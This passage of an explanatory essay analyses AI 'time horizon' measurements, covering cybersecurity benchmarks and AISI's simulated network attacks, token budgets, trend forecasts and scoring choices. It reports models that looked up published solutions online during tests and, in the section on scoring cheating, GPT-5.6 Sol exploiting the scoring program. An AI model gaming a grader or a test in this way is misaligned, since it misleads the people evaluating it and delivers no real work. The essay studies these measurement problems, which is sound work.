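| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | AI-assisted estimates |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Mostly first-solve times |

The best models of the time had a 50% time horizon of about 6 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months. Peters also measured how well human time predicted each model's results, using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

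pseudo-R² = 1 − log *L*<sub>curve</sub> / log *L*<sub>constant</sub>

Here *L*<sub>curve</sub> is the probability that the fitted curve gives to the model's actual pattern of successes and failures. *L*<sub>constant</sub> is the probability of that same pattern under a forecast that gives every task the same chance of success, regardless of human time. The pseudo-R² is 0 if human time doesn't improve the forecast and 1 if it predicts every result perfectly.

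Peters got pseudo-R² values between 0.25 and 0.40, which he says researchers generally consider a good fit. If a model solves half of all tasks, a forecast that gives every task the same chance of success assigns a probability of 50% to each actual result. Forecasts based on human time raise the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the actual results to about 59% at a pseudo-R² of 0.25 and about 66% at 0.40. Human time therefore helps predict success, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any particular task.

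These values can't be compared with the R² of 0.83 for METR's suite, because that figure is based on models' average success and uses a different formula. Peters's datasets include 362 short command-line tasks, about two-thirds of the total. Part of the fit comes from distinguishing these tasks from CTF challenges, which is easier than distinguishing a one-hour challenge from a four-hour one.

The 6-minute horizon was about a tenth of the roughly one-hour horizon METR reported for software tasks. Peters suspects this gap arose partly because elite competition teams are faster than METR's baseliners. He used Cybench's times as reference points when estimating times for the other CTF challenges, so any error in Cybench's times would have affected those estimates too. When a reader objected that first-solve times are the fastest in a group rather than typical, Peters agreed that this could be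 a significant reason for the low horizons.

He also ran each model only once per task and allowed at most 25 actions on the longer challenges. The smaller o4-mini did slightly better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he attributes mainly to chance. Some of the existing benchmark tasks were impossible. In several runs, models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

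Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026 that covers the same five datasets and two others that test agents on known weaknesses in real software. Clark (2026) explains in his AI newsletter, *Import AI 452*, that Lyptus also produced a set of 291 tasks with time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate.

Lyptus estimated 50% time horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

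The time horizon rises from 6 minutes in Peters's study to 3.2 hours in Lyptus's, or about five doublings. The models that Peters tested came out less than a year before Claude Opus 4.6, so if progress alone explained the increase, the horizon would have doubled about every two months, nearly three times as fast as in Lyptus's trend. Much of the difference must come from the choice of tasks, the human times and the limits on the agents, so horizons from different security studies shouldn't be combined into one trend.

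Claude Opus 4.6's security horizon is also about a quarter of its published 12-hour horizon on METR's suite. METR's correction for errors in the human times would reduce this roughly fourfold gap to a little over twofold. Both gaps are smaller than the tenfold gap in Peters's study, which suggests that most of his gap came from how he measured horizons.

### The AI Security Institute's horizons

AISI focuses on the 80% time horizon rather than the 50% one. Each task in its suite is narrow and tests a specific skill in a self-contained setting. Agents use a simple scaffold and can process at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that, under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

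On METR's suite, 50% horizons are typically about five times as long as 80% horizons. If the same ratio applies to AISI's suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes on that suite, compared with about 2 hours on METR's software tasks. This rough comparison again suggests that the gap between security and software is much smaller than Peters found.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons doubled every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% success levels. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, doubling every 8 months would make horizons about 2.8 times as long, while doubling every 4.7 months would make them about 5.9 times as long.

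Both estimates rely on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for it. But this check can't detect an error that affects all the models, such as ratings that are too high for a set of long tasks. AISI notes that METR's software results give a similar doubling time.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend. Its suite can't settle the question, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

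Both models failed so few long tasks that the upper ends of their confidence intervals are very high, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

GPT-5.5 still fails on other tasks. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that the model averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set. If this set belongs to the same suite, which has four difficulty levels, most of GPT-5.5's failures must be on tasks rated at less than eight hours. Ranking tasks by human time would then put some in the wrong order of difficulty for this model. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance.

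### A simulated network attack

Narrow tasks leave out much of what a long attack requires, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The estimate covers only one exercise, so AISI doesn't use it to calculate time horizons.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, according to the business technology site UC Today. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the first version AISI tested finished 3 of 10 attempts and a later one finished 6. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

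Ten attempts are too few to show that the later Mythos Preview was better on this network, since chance could easily produce a difference of three. But the later version also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a new version of an existing model can meaningfully change its estimates.

Pass-or-fail scoring would give Claude Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step. Counting steps shows that it completed about half of the attack's steps, and can reveal progress before any model finishes. The count doesn't show how many hours of human work the agent completed, because some steps may take longer than others. Sixteen of the 32 steps could represent much more or much less than 10 of the 20 hours.

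The steps also help show whether an agent fails at random or gets stuck in particular places. If every step carried the same risk and one failure ended the attempt, an agent that averaged 16 steps should finish about one attempt in five. Human time gives a similar forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, about a 17% chance on a 20-hour task, using Lyptus's 3.2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86. No model before Mythos Preview finished, which suggests that some steps were much harder than others. This evidence is weak, because an agent with a one-in-five chance would still fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time.

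Cybench measures partial progress differently, by dividing each challenge into subtasks, which are questions that lead the agent towards the flag. Zhang and colleagues reported how many challenges each model solved without these questions, how many it solved with them, and the share of subtasks it answered correctly.

| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with subtasks | Subtasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
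| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

A different model ranks first on each measure. A pass-or-fail score would not show that o1-preview answered nearly half of the subtasks correctly. But the subtask questions also hinted at what to look for, and the competing teams didn't have those hints. With subtasks, GPT-4o solved a challenge with a first-solve time of 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the more flexible terminal and three attempts, solved one with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. The hints made human time a noisier predictor of these results.

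Performance on narrow tasks doesn't fully predict performance on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI found that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks.

*Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found a larger difference for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model did well on bounded tasks but completed none of the long scenarios in the company's CyScenarioBench. Lyptus had estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for this model. That estimate may be right for tasks like those in Lyptus's study but overstate what the model can do in an operation that needs long-range planning.

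### Networks without defenders

AISI describes its simulated networks as undefended, although Digital Today reports that they include defences. The networks are also small, and the agent starts with access to the network it is attacking. No one notices and blocks an agent that makes repeated mistakes, so most errors only waste time and tokens.

Defenders could end the attempt after an early mistake, or change the network during the attack so that what the agent had learned was out of date. Irreversible mistakes and changing environments both add to the messiness score, so an agent would probably succeed less often on a task with a defended network than on an equally long task with an undefended one.

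Human attackers would also find a defended network harder, so the 20-hour estimate wouldn't apply to it. Until researchers measure both human time and agent success on a defended network, a 6-in-10 success rate on "The Last Ones" can't be used to predict how often agents would succeed against a real company with a security team.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that assessments probably now need active defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for agents. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Two agents with the same success rate may have faced very different opponents. AISI plans to add active defences to its own tests.

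### Does one insight replace hours of work?

A security challenge can take a person hours because they need time to think of the right idea, even if carrying it out takes minutes. Human time would then mostly measure how long people take to think of the idea. An agent could complete a task that takes people many hours if it thought of the idea immediately, but without the idea it would fail however long it worked.

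First-solve times would be especially misleading for challenges that depend on having the right idea. Suppose 100 teams work independently and the idea is equally likely to come to each of them in any minute. On average, the fastest team would need only a hundredth of the time a typical team needs. On a challenge that takes a typical team ten hours of steady work, the fastest team might finish only a few hours sooner. Two challenges that take a typical team equally long could therefore have very different first-solve times.

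Some evidence suggests that agents' success depends partly on whether they find the ideas a task requires. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that models struggled with insights that take experts time to work out. No model solved Cybench's longest challenge, even when the subtasks pointed to one of the methods it required. By contrast, GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, although AISI says an expert might need about 12 hours. The model may have found the key insight quickly, but agents also read and write much faster than people.

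*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that security professionals' active working time didn't correlate with their success in a penetration test, where they looked for weaknesses in an organisation's systems with its permission. Each participant found between 3 and 13 valid weaknesses. Most of the 49 distinct weaknesses were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that the participants took different approaches.

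This result compares people, so longer tasks may still be harder than shorter ones. The study also measured active time by typing, which misses time spent reading or thinking. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare agents' success on challenges that take people a similar amount of time, some because they require an insight and others because they require a lot of work.

### Do known techniques favour models?

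Language models are trained on far more text about security than any person could read. If a challenge combines known techniques from several specialties, a person may spend hours finding and learning them, while a model may produce them immediately. A challenge that requires a new technique could take a person just as long but be much harder for the model. These differences would make human time a weaker predictor of model success.

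The available data mostly concern the narrower problem that a model may have seen the solution to a particular challenge. Zhang and colleagues describe an example from the work behind the NYU CTF dataset. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score in a competition's 2022 final but scored no points in the 2023 final, which was held after the model's training data ended. Exposure to published solutions is a likely explanation, although the 2023 challenges may also have been harder.

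Peters is nearly certain that models had seen many of his tasks during training. He cites analyses in which such exposure raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. In the original Cybench results, nearly all successes by models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet were on challenges published after the models' training data ended, so memorised solutions can't explain most of these successes.

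Neither finding shows how much models gain from recalling general techniques. To measure this, researchers would have to label new challenges by whether known methods are enough to solve them, then compare models' success on challenges that take humans the same time. The analysis of METR's tasks that tried something similar wasn't specific to security and found only a barely significant effect.

### How computing budgets change the horizon

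The effect of token budgets is much better supported by data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, this roughly 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress, without any change to the model.

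With METR's typical slope of 0.86, these horizons would give the model about a 31% chance of success on an eight-hour security task with two million tokens and about 56% with ten million. A forecast for a security task should therefore account for the agent's token budget and use a horizon measured with a similar budget.

AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit low so that horizons are measurable and comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit may understate progress.

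A low token limit can also make human time look like a better predictor than it is. Tasks that take people longer often require more tokens, so a low limit stops agents more often on long tasks than on short ones. Some of the drop in success on long tasks then comes from the limit rather than the agent's ability. GPT-5.5's results on AISI's six longest tasks are a small example, because its only failures disappeared when AISI removed the limit.

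## Using human time to forecast new models and longer tasks

Forecasters use human completion time to predict whether a model that METR has already tested will complete a new task, how well a future model will do on tasks of known length, and how well any model will do on tasks longer than those in the suite. The evidence is strongest for tested models and weakest for very long tasks.

### A tested model on a new task

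A forecaster can estimate a tested model's chance of success on a new task by putting the task's human time into the logistic formula. The estimate is informative if the task resembles the suite's tasks in its kind of work, scoring and need for context. The agent also needs similar tools and a similar token budget, and the human time must roughly match how long a newcomer would take.

Usually nobody has timed a new task, so the forecaster has to estimate its length. About 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, and a task looks like an hour's work. The formula gives a 64% chance of success. If the task really takes 15 minutes, the chance is 86%, and if it takes four hours, the chance is 36%. Averaging over errors of this size gives a forecast of about 63%, almost the same as before. If the estimates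 are right on average, their individual errors therefore have little effect on the forecast success rate for a hundred such tasks, but the forecast for a single task can be far off.

The kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on coding agents inside the company, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a forecaster who knows only that a task takes three hours should look for results on similar work before relying on the 46% figure.

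### From a trend to a future model

A future model has no measured horizon, so forecasters extrapolate from earlier models. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's 50% time horizon, *h*, against its release date, *d*:

log *h* = *a* + *bd*

The line's slope, *b*, gives the doubling time, which is log 2 / *b*. The line minimizes the squared errors in log *h*, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

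To forecast a later model, one can start from a current model's horizon and multiply:

future horizon = current horizon × 2<sup>days ahead / doubling time</sup>

If the horizon doubles every 207 days, a five-hour horizon would grow to 17 hours in a year. At a slope of 0.86, the chance of success on an eight-hour task would rise from 40% to 66% over the same year.

This forecast assumes that progress continues at the fitted rate and that the future model is among the best of its time, because the trend describes leading models. It also assumes that the new model's success falls with task length about as steeply as earlier models' success did. If developers train a model on tasks very similar to those in the suite, its horizon may rise without a comparable gain on other tasks of the same length.

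Kwa and colleagues trust the trend's slope more than any single model's horizon, because errors shared by all models move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't use an S-shaped trend because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

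### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR compared the doubling times from its original suite with those from Time Horizon 1.1. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

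The 196-day figure is slightly shorter than the paper's 207 days because it includes models released later in 2025. METR didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons for the new suite's long-run trend.

A doubling time of 207 days means horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year. At 131 days they grow about 7-fold, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The data don't clearly favour any one of these forecasts.

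When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although it also used a slightly different set of models. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizons and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend line steeper.

The estimates since 2024 also rest on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025 and said they had little confidence in the trend for that period alone. All the figures in the table predate METR's correction of its regularization error, and the correction should make the doubling times somewhat longer.

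The flat stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes may explain some of the recent speedup, because horizons grow quickly there with little gain in ability. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes on the newer suite and o1's was about 39 minutes on the original, so models crossed the flat stretch in the years when the trend seemed to speed up. They can't gain from it again, which is a reason not to assume that horizons will keep doubling every 89 days.

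METR's selection of models adds a smaller uncertainty. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026 the page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Why the doubling time matters more than the starting point

An error in the current horizon changes every later forecast by the same factor. If the best model's horizon is 10 hours rather than the estimated 5, every later forecast should be twice as long. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling. The table shows the forecast horizon after two years.

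| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 58 hours | 115 hours |
| 131 days | 238 hours | 476 hours |
| 89 days | 1,470 hours | 2,950 hours |

Doubling the starting horizon doubles the result, but moving from the slowest growth rate to the fastest makes it about 26 times as long.

Forecast dates also depend on the assumed starting horizon and growth rate. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from a 5-hour horizon, a model would reach 167 hours in about 34 months at the slowest rate and 15 months at the fastest. Starting from 10 hours brings each date forward by one doubling time, which is three to seven months depending on the rate.

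For a model due in the next few months, the forecast depends more on the estimate of the current horizon than on the assumed growth rate. The slowest and fastest forecasts take about five months to differ by a factor of two, and the confidence interval for a strong model's current horizon is already wider than that.

Forecasts of success on a given task are also less sensitive to the assumed growth rate than forecasts of the horizon. If the horizon is five hours today, the forecast for a year from now ranges from 17 hours at the slowest rate to 86 hours at the fastest, while the forecast chance of success on an eight-hour task ranges only from 66% to 89%. Disagreement about the trend therefore matters much less for predicting whether next year's models will handle a day's work than for predicting when models will handle a year's work.

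### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast when a model would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years starting in mid-2028. When they used only the 2024–2025 trend, about half of the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. The intervals account for noise in the data and some choices of method, but not for changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the larger sources of uncertainty.

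It is too early to score this forecast, but progress since then has been faster than the 207-day trend. In April 2025, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Growth at the trend rate would have raised that to about 5 hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of 12 hours. METR's correction for errors in the human times reduces the 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, still well above 5 hours. Starting from o3 also overstates what the old trend predicted, because o3 was already above the trend line.

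If horizons had gone back to doubling every 207 days after Claude Opus 4.6, they would reach one month in about April 2028, or August 2028 if we start from the corrected figure. Both dates are close to the early end of the 2025 forecast.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, after Claude Opus 4.6's result and with ten months of the year left, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

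Cotra's original forecast may turn out better than she feared. With a 207-day doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 36 hours by the end of December, near the top of her range. The corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes would grow to about 23 hours, almost exactly her median. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. But METR's measurements on Time Horizon 1.1 are unreliable above 16 hours, so METR can't use that suite to tell whether the best model has reached 24 hours or 40.

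A forecast for a different kind of horizon failed more clearly. *Think Fast* measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model has nearly saturated the task suite, but even the low end of the estimate's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

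Forecasters have also been too optimistic about progress. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario "AI 2027" predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a working week. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts.

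### Whether the trend will speed up or slow down

Kwa and colleagues thought that training models specifically to act as agents, and later automating AI research, would probably speed up the trend. They thought limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Anthropic combines benchmark results into a capability index, and its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. If the same change applied to time horizons, a doubling time of 207 days would fall to about 109.

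Naam is less sure. He thinks much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

The online essay *METR Time Horizons* instead forecasts slower progress from 2026 or 2027. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about 10-fold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with about 3-fold a year before 2024. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Developers can expand this training very quickly while it is a small part of their spending, but once it makes up a sizable share, it can't keep growing much faster than their total spending.

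A line fitted to past release dates can't settle this disagreement, because it can show the change only after several models have moved away from the old trend.

The growth rate on METR's tasks may also differ from the rate on real work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. METR-style horizons estimated from capability scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Some of this gap probably arises because the times come from different people. An expert who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

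Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. OpenAI's published figures give a more mixed result. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough illustration, drawing a logistic curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

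| Month | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 10 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, much as on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two broad ranges of estimated times are too few to measure either growth rate well, but they do show that the 50% and 80% horizons, which grew at similar rates on METR's suite, may not do so elsewhere. Forecasts for real work should therefore specify a success rate.

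### Tasks longer than the suite

Forecasting success on a task longer than any in the suite requires assuming that the fitted curve keeps its shape beyond the data and that longer tasks differ from shorter ones mainly in length. The second assumption is doubtful for month-long tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month for their forecast partly because new employees finish learning the job and start to be useful after about that long. A month-long task could therefore test whether a model can build up the context that METR's tasks deliberately leave out.

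Saturation makes even the horizon hard to measure, because METR can't estimate where a model's success falls to 50% without tasks that the model often fails. The horizons below for the first three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is METR's estimate and the 80% horizon is an approximate figure from Naam.

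| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | about 4 hours |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are at least 16 hours long. If a model completes three of five independent 20-hour tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%. With a slope of 0.86, these rates correspond to horizons of about 2.6 hours and 575 hours. Results on shorter tasks rule out the lowest values, but the suite has too few long tasks to rule out the highest. If the model completes all five, the results put no upper limit on its horizon.

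The 80% horizon is more useful at this stage. For Claude Mythos Preview it is about 4 hours, and the suite still has both shorter and longer tasks, so estimating it requires no extrapolation beyond the tested lengths. Problems with the longest tasks can still affect the estimate.

### How to score cheating

Strong models also sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting the scoring program. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs where the model cheated.

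A simple example shows how the choice can matter so much. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. With a slope of 0.86, and using only these attempts, the horizons would be:

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 7.5 hours |
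| Leave them out | 50% | 20 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 54 hours |

A flatter curve would spread these horizons further apart. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent would have failed every time without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as in the runs where it didn't cheat, but agents may cheat most on tasks they can't do.

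A cheating run is a failure for someone who needs finished work, so the lowest figure is the most relevant to them, though it may understate what the model could do if developers stopped it from cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A change in how METR scores cheating could therefore look like a large change in the trend.

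### Replacement suites

Longer tasks would reduce saturation, but they are difficult to make. METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks. A METR researcher has said that the tasks were less representative than the existing ones, and that models seemed to have partly saturated the set before it was finished.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore poor evidence of how models will perform on long tasks that have no clear measure of success.

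Another METR researcher expects the cost of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. He also thinks few tasks longer than 16 hours are fully self-contained, so very long horizons would mean less even if METR could measure them. METR might instead estimate task lengths with AI judges calibrated against human times, or use observations of real work. He thinks METR may be able to tell next year whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

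### Predicting from other models' results

Earlier models' results on a task can improve the forecast for the next model, but if no model has attempted the task, forecasters have only its human time and other features. *BRIDGE* can't help with such a task either, because it learns a task's difficulty from models' results before converting it into human time. On METR's tasks, its line relating difficulty to human time had an R² of 0.81, but the line was fitted to those same tasks. Cybench is a better test because *BRIDGE* didn't use Cybench's human times to fit the line. There, the R² between predicted and recorded times was 0.45, and 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded first-solve time.

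Cybench has only 40 challenges, and *BRIDGE* left out those that none of its models solved. The results show only that such a challenge is hard, so its predicted length would be close to a guess. *BRIDGE* therefore can't reliably predict the length of the tasks that matter most for forecasts beyond models' current limits.

The study also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate an expert's time from the task descriptions. On Cybench, they ranked the tasks roughly correctly but gave times consistently longer than the recorded first-solve times. The longer estimates may be partly right, since a typical expert would take longer than the first solver. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates were too similar to separate the longer time ranges well, and *BRIDGE* agreed much better with the human annotations.

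*BRIDGE* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months across several benchmarks, and the 80% horizon about every seven. This supports the long-run trend, but it isn't fully independent of METR's human times. *BRIDGE* estimated a horizon of about two hours for the best model of late 2025, less than half of METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, so the two methods agree better on the rate of growth than on the length of the horizon. Randomly removing half of the observed results hardly changed the study's ranking of tasks by difficulty. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they accurately predict how new models will perform.

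Forecasters can also use a model's general capability score to estimate a horizon that METR hasn't measured. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd used a similar conversion for his figure of 30 to 40 hours. An error of five points changes the estimate by a factor of two, and no measured horizons support the rule at the lengths where forecasters now need it.

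Task features such as messiness could improve all these forecasts, but most of the evidence so far comes from fits to tasks that researchers had already scored. In Fithian's test, the most relevant one on unseen tasks, a model that included task families predicted success better than human time alone.

### Does the horizon add anything to an average score?

Critics of METR's graph argue that the horizon is little more than average accuracy in different units. One critic reproduced much the same exponential trend using only each model's overall score and assuming the same slope for all models.

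This criticism is largely right for models tested on the same suite. Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly over 15 doublings in length, starting at 2 seconds, and each model completes nearly all the tasks up to some length and few beyond it. A model that scores 60% then has a horizon nine doublings above 2 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One that scores 70% has a horizon of about 48 minutes, so the scores alone are enough to rank the two models.

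Converting a score to a time horizon in minutes requires human completion times. Without them, a 70% score can't be used to forecast success on an eight-hour task outside the suite, or be compared with a 70% score on a suite of longer tasks. The horizon makes both possible, but it can be trusted only to the extent that the human times are accurate and the tasks are similar.

The same critics point out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons for most of 2025. If those tasks were evenly spread and equally weighted, completing one more would raise a horizon by about 10%. Luck on two or three tasks could therefore affect the ranking of two similar models, but it couldn't account for horizons growing from seconds to hours.

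A cause that affects many of the tasks at once is more serious. Most of the tasks in this range involved cybersecurity competitions or machine learning, which developers deliberately train their models to do. If such training let a model complete all 14, its horizon could rise fourfold even if it hadn't improved much at other work. This is less of a problem for the long-run trend, because Kwa and colleagues found similar growth from 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA questions, though it was about 20% faster than the trend since 2019.

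Removing the SWAA questions weakens the relation between human time and average success. When a reader repeated METR's fit without them, the R² fell from 0.83 to about 0.51, but the drop in success per doubling of task length stayed almost the same.
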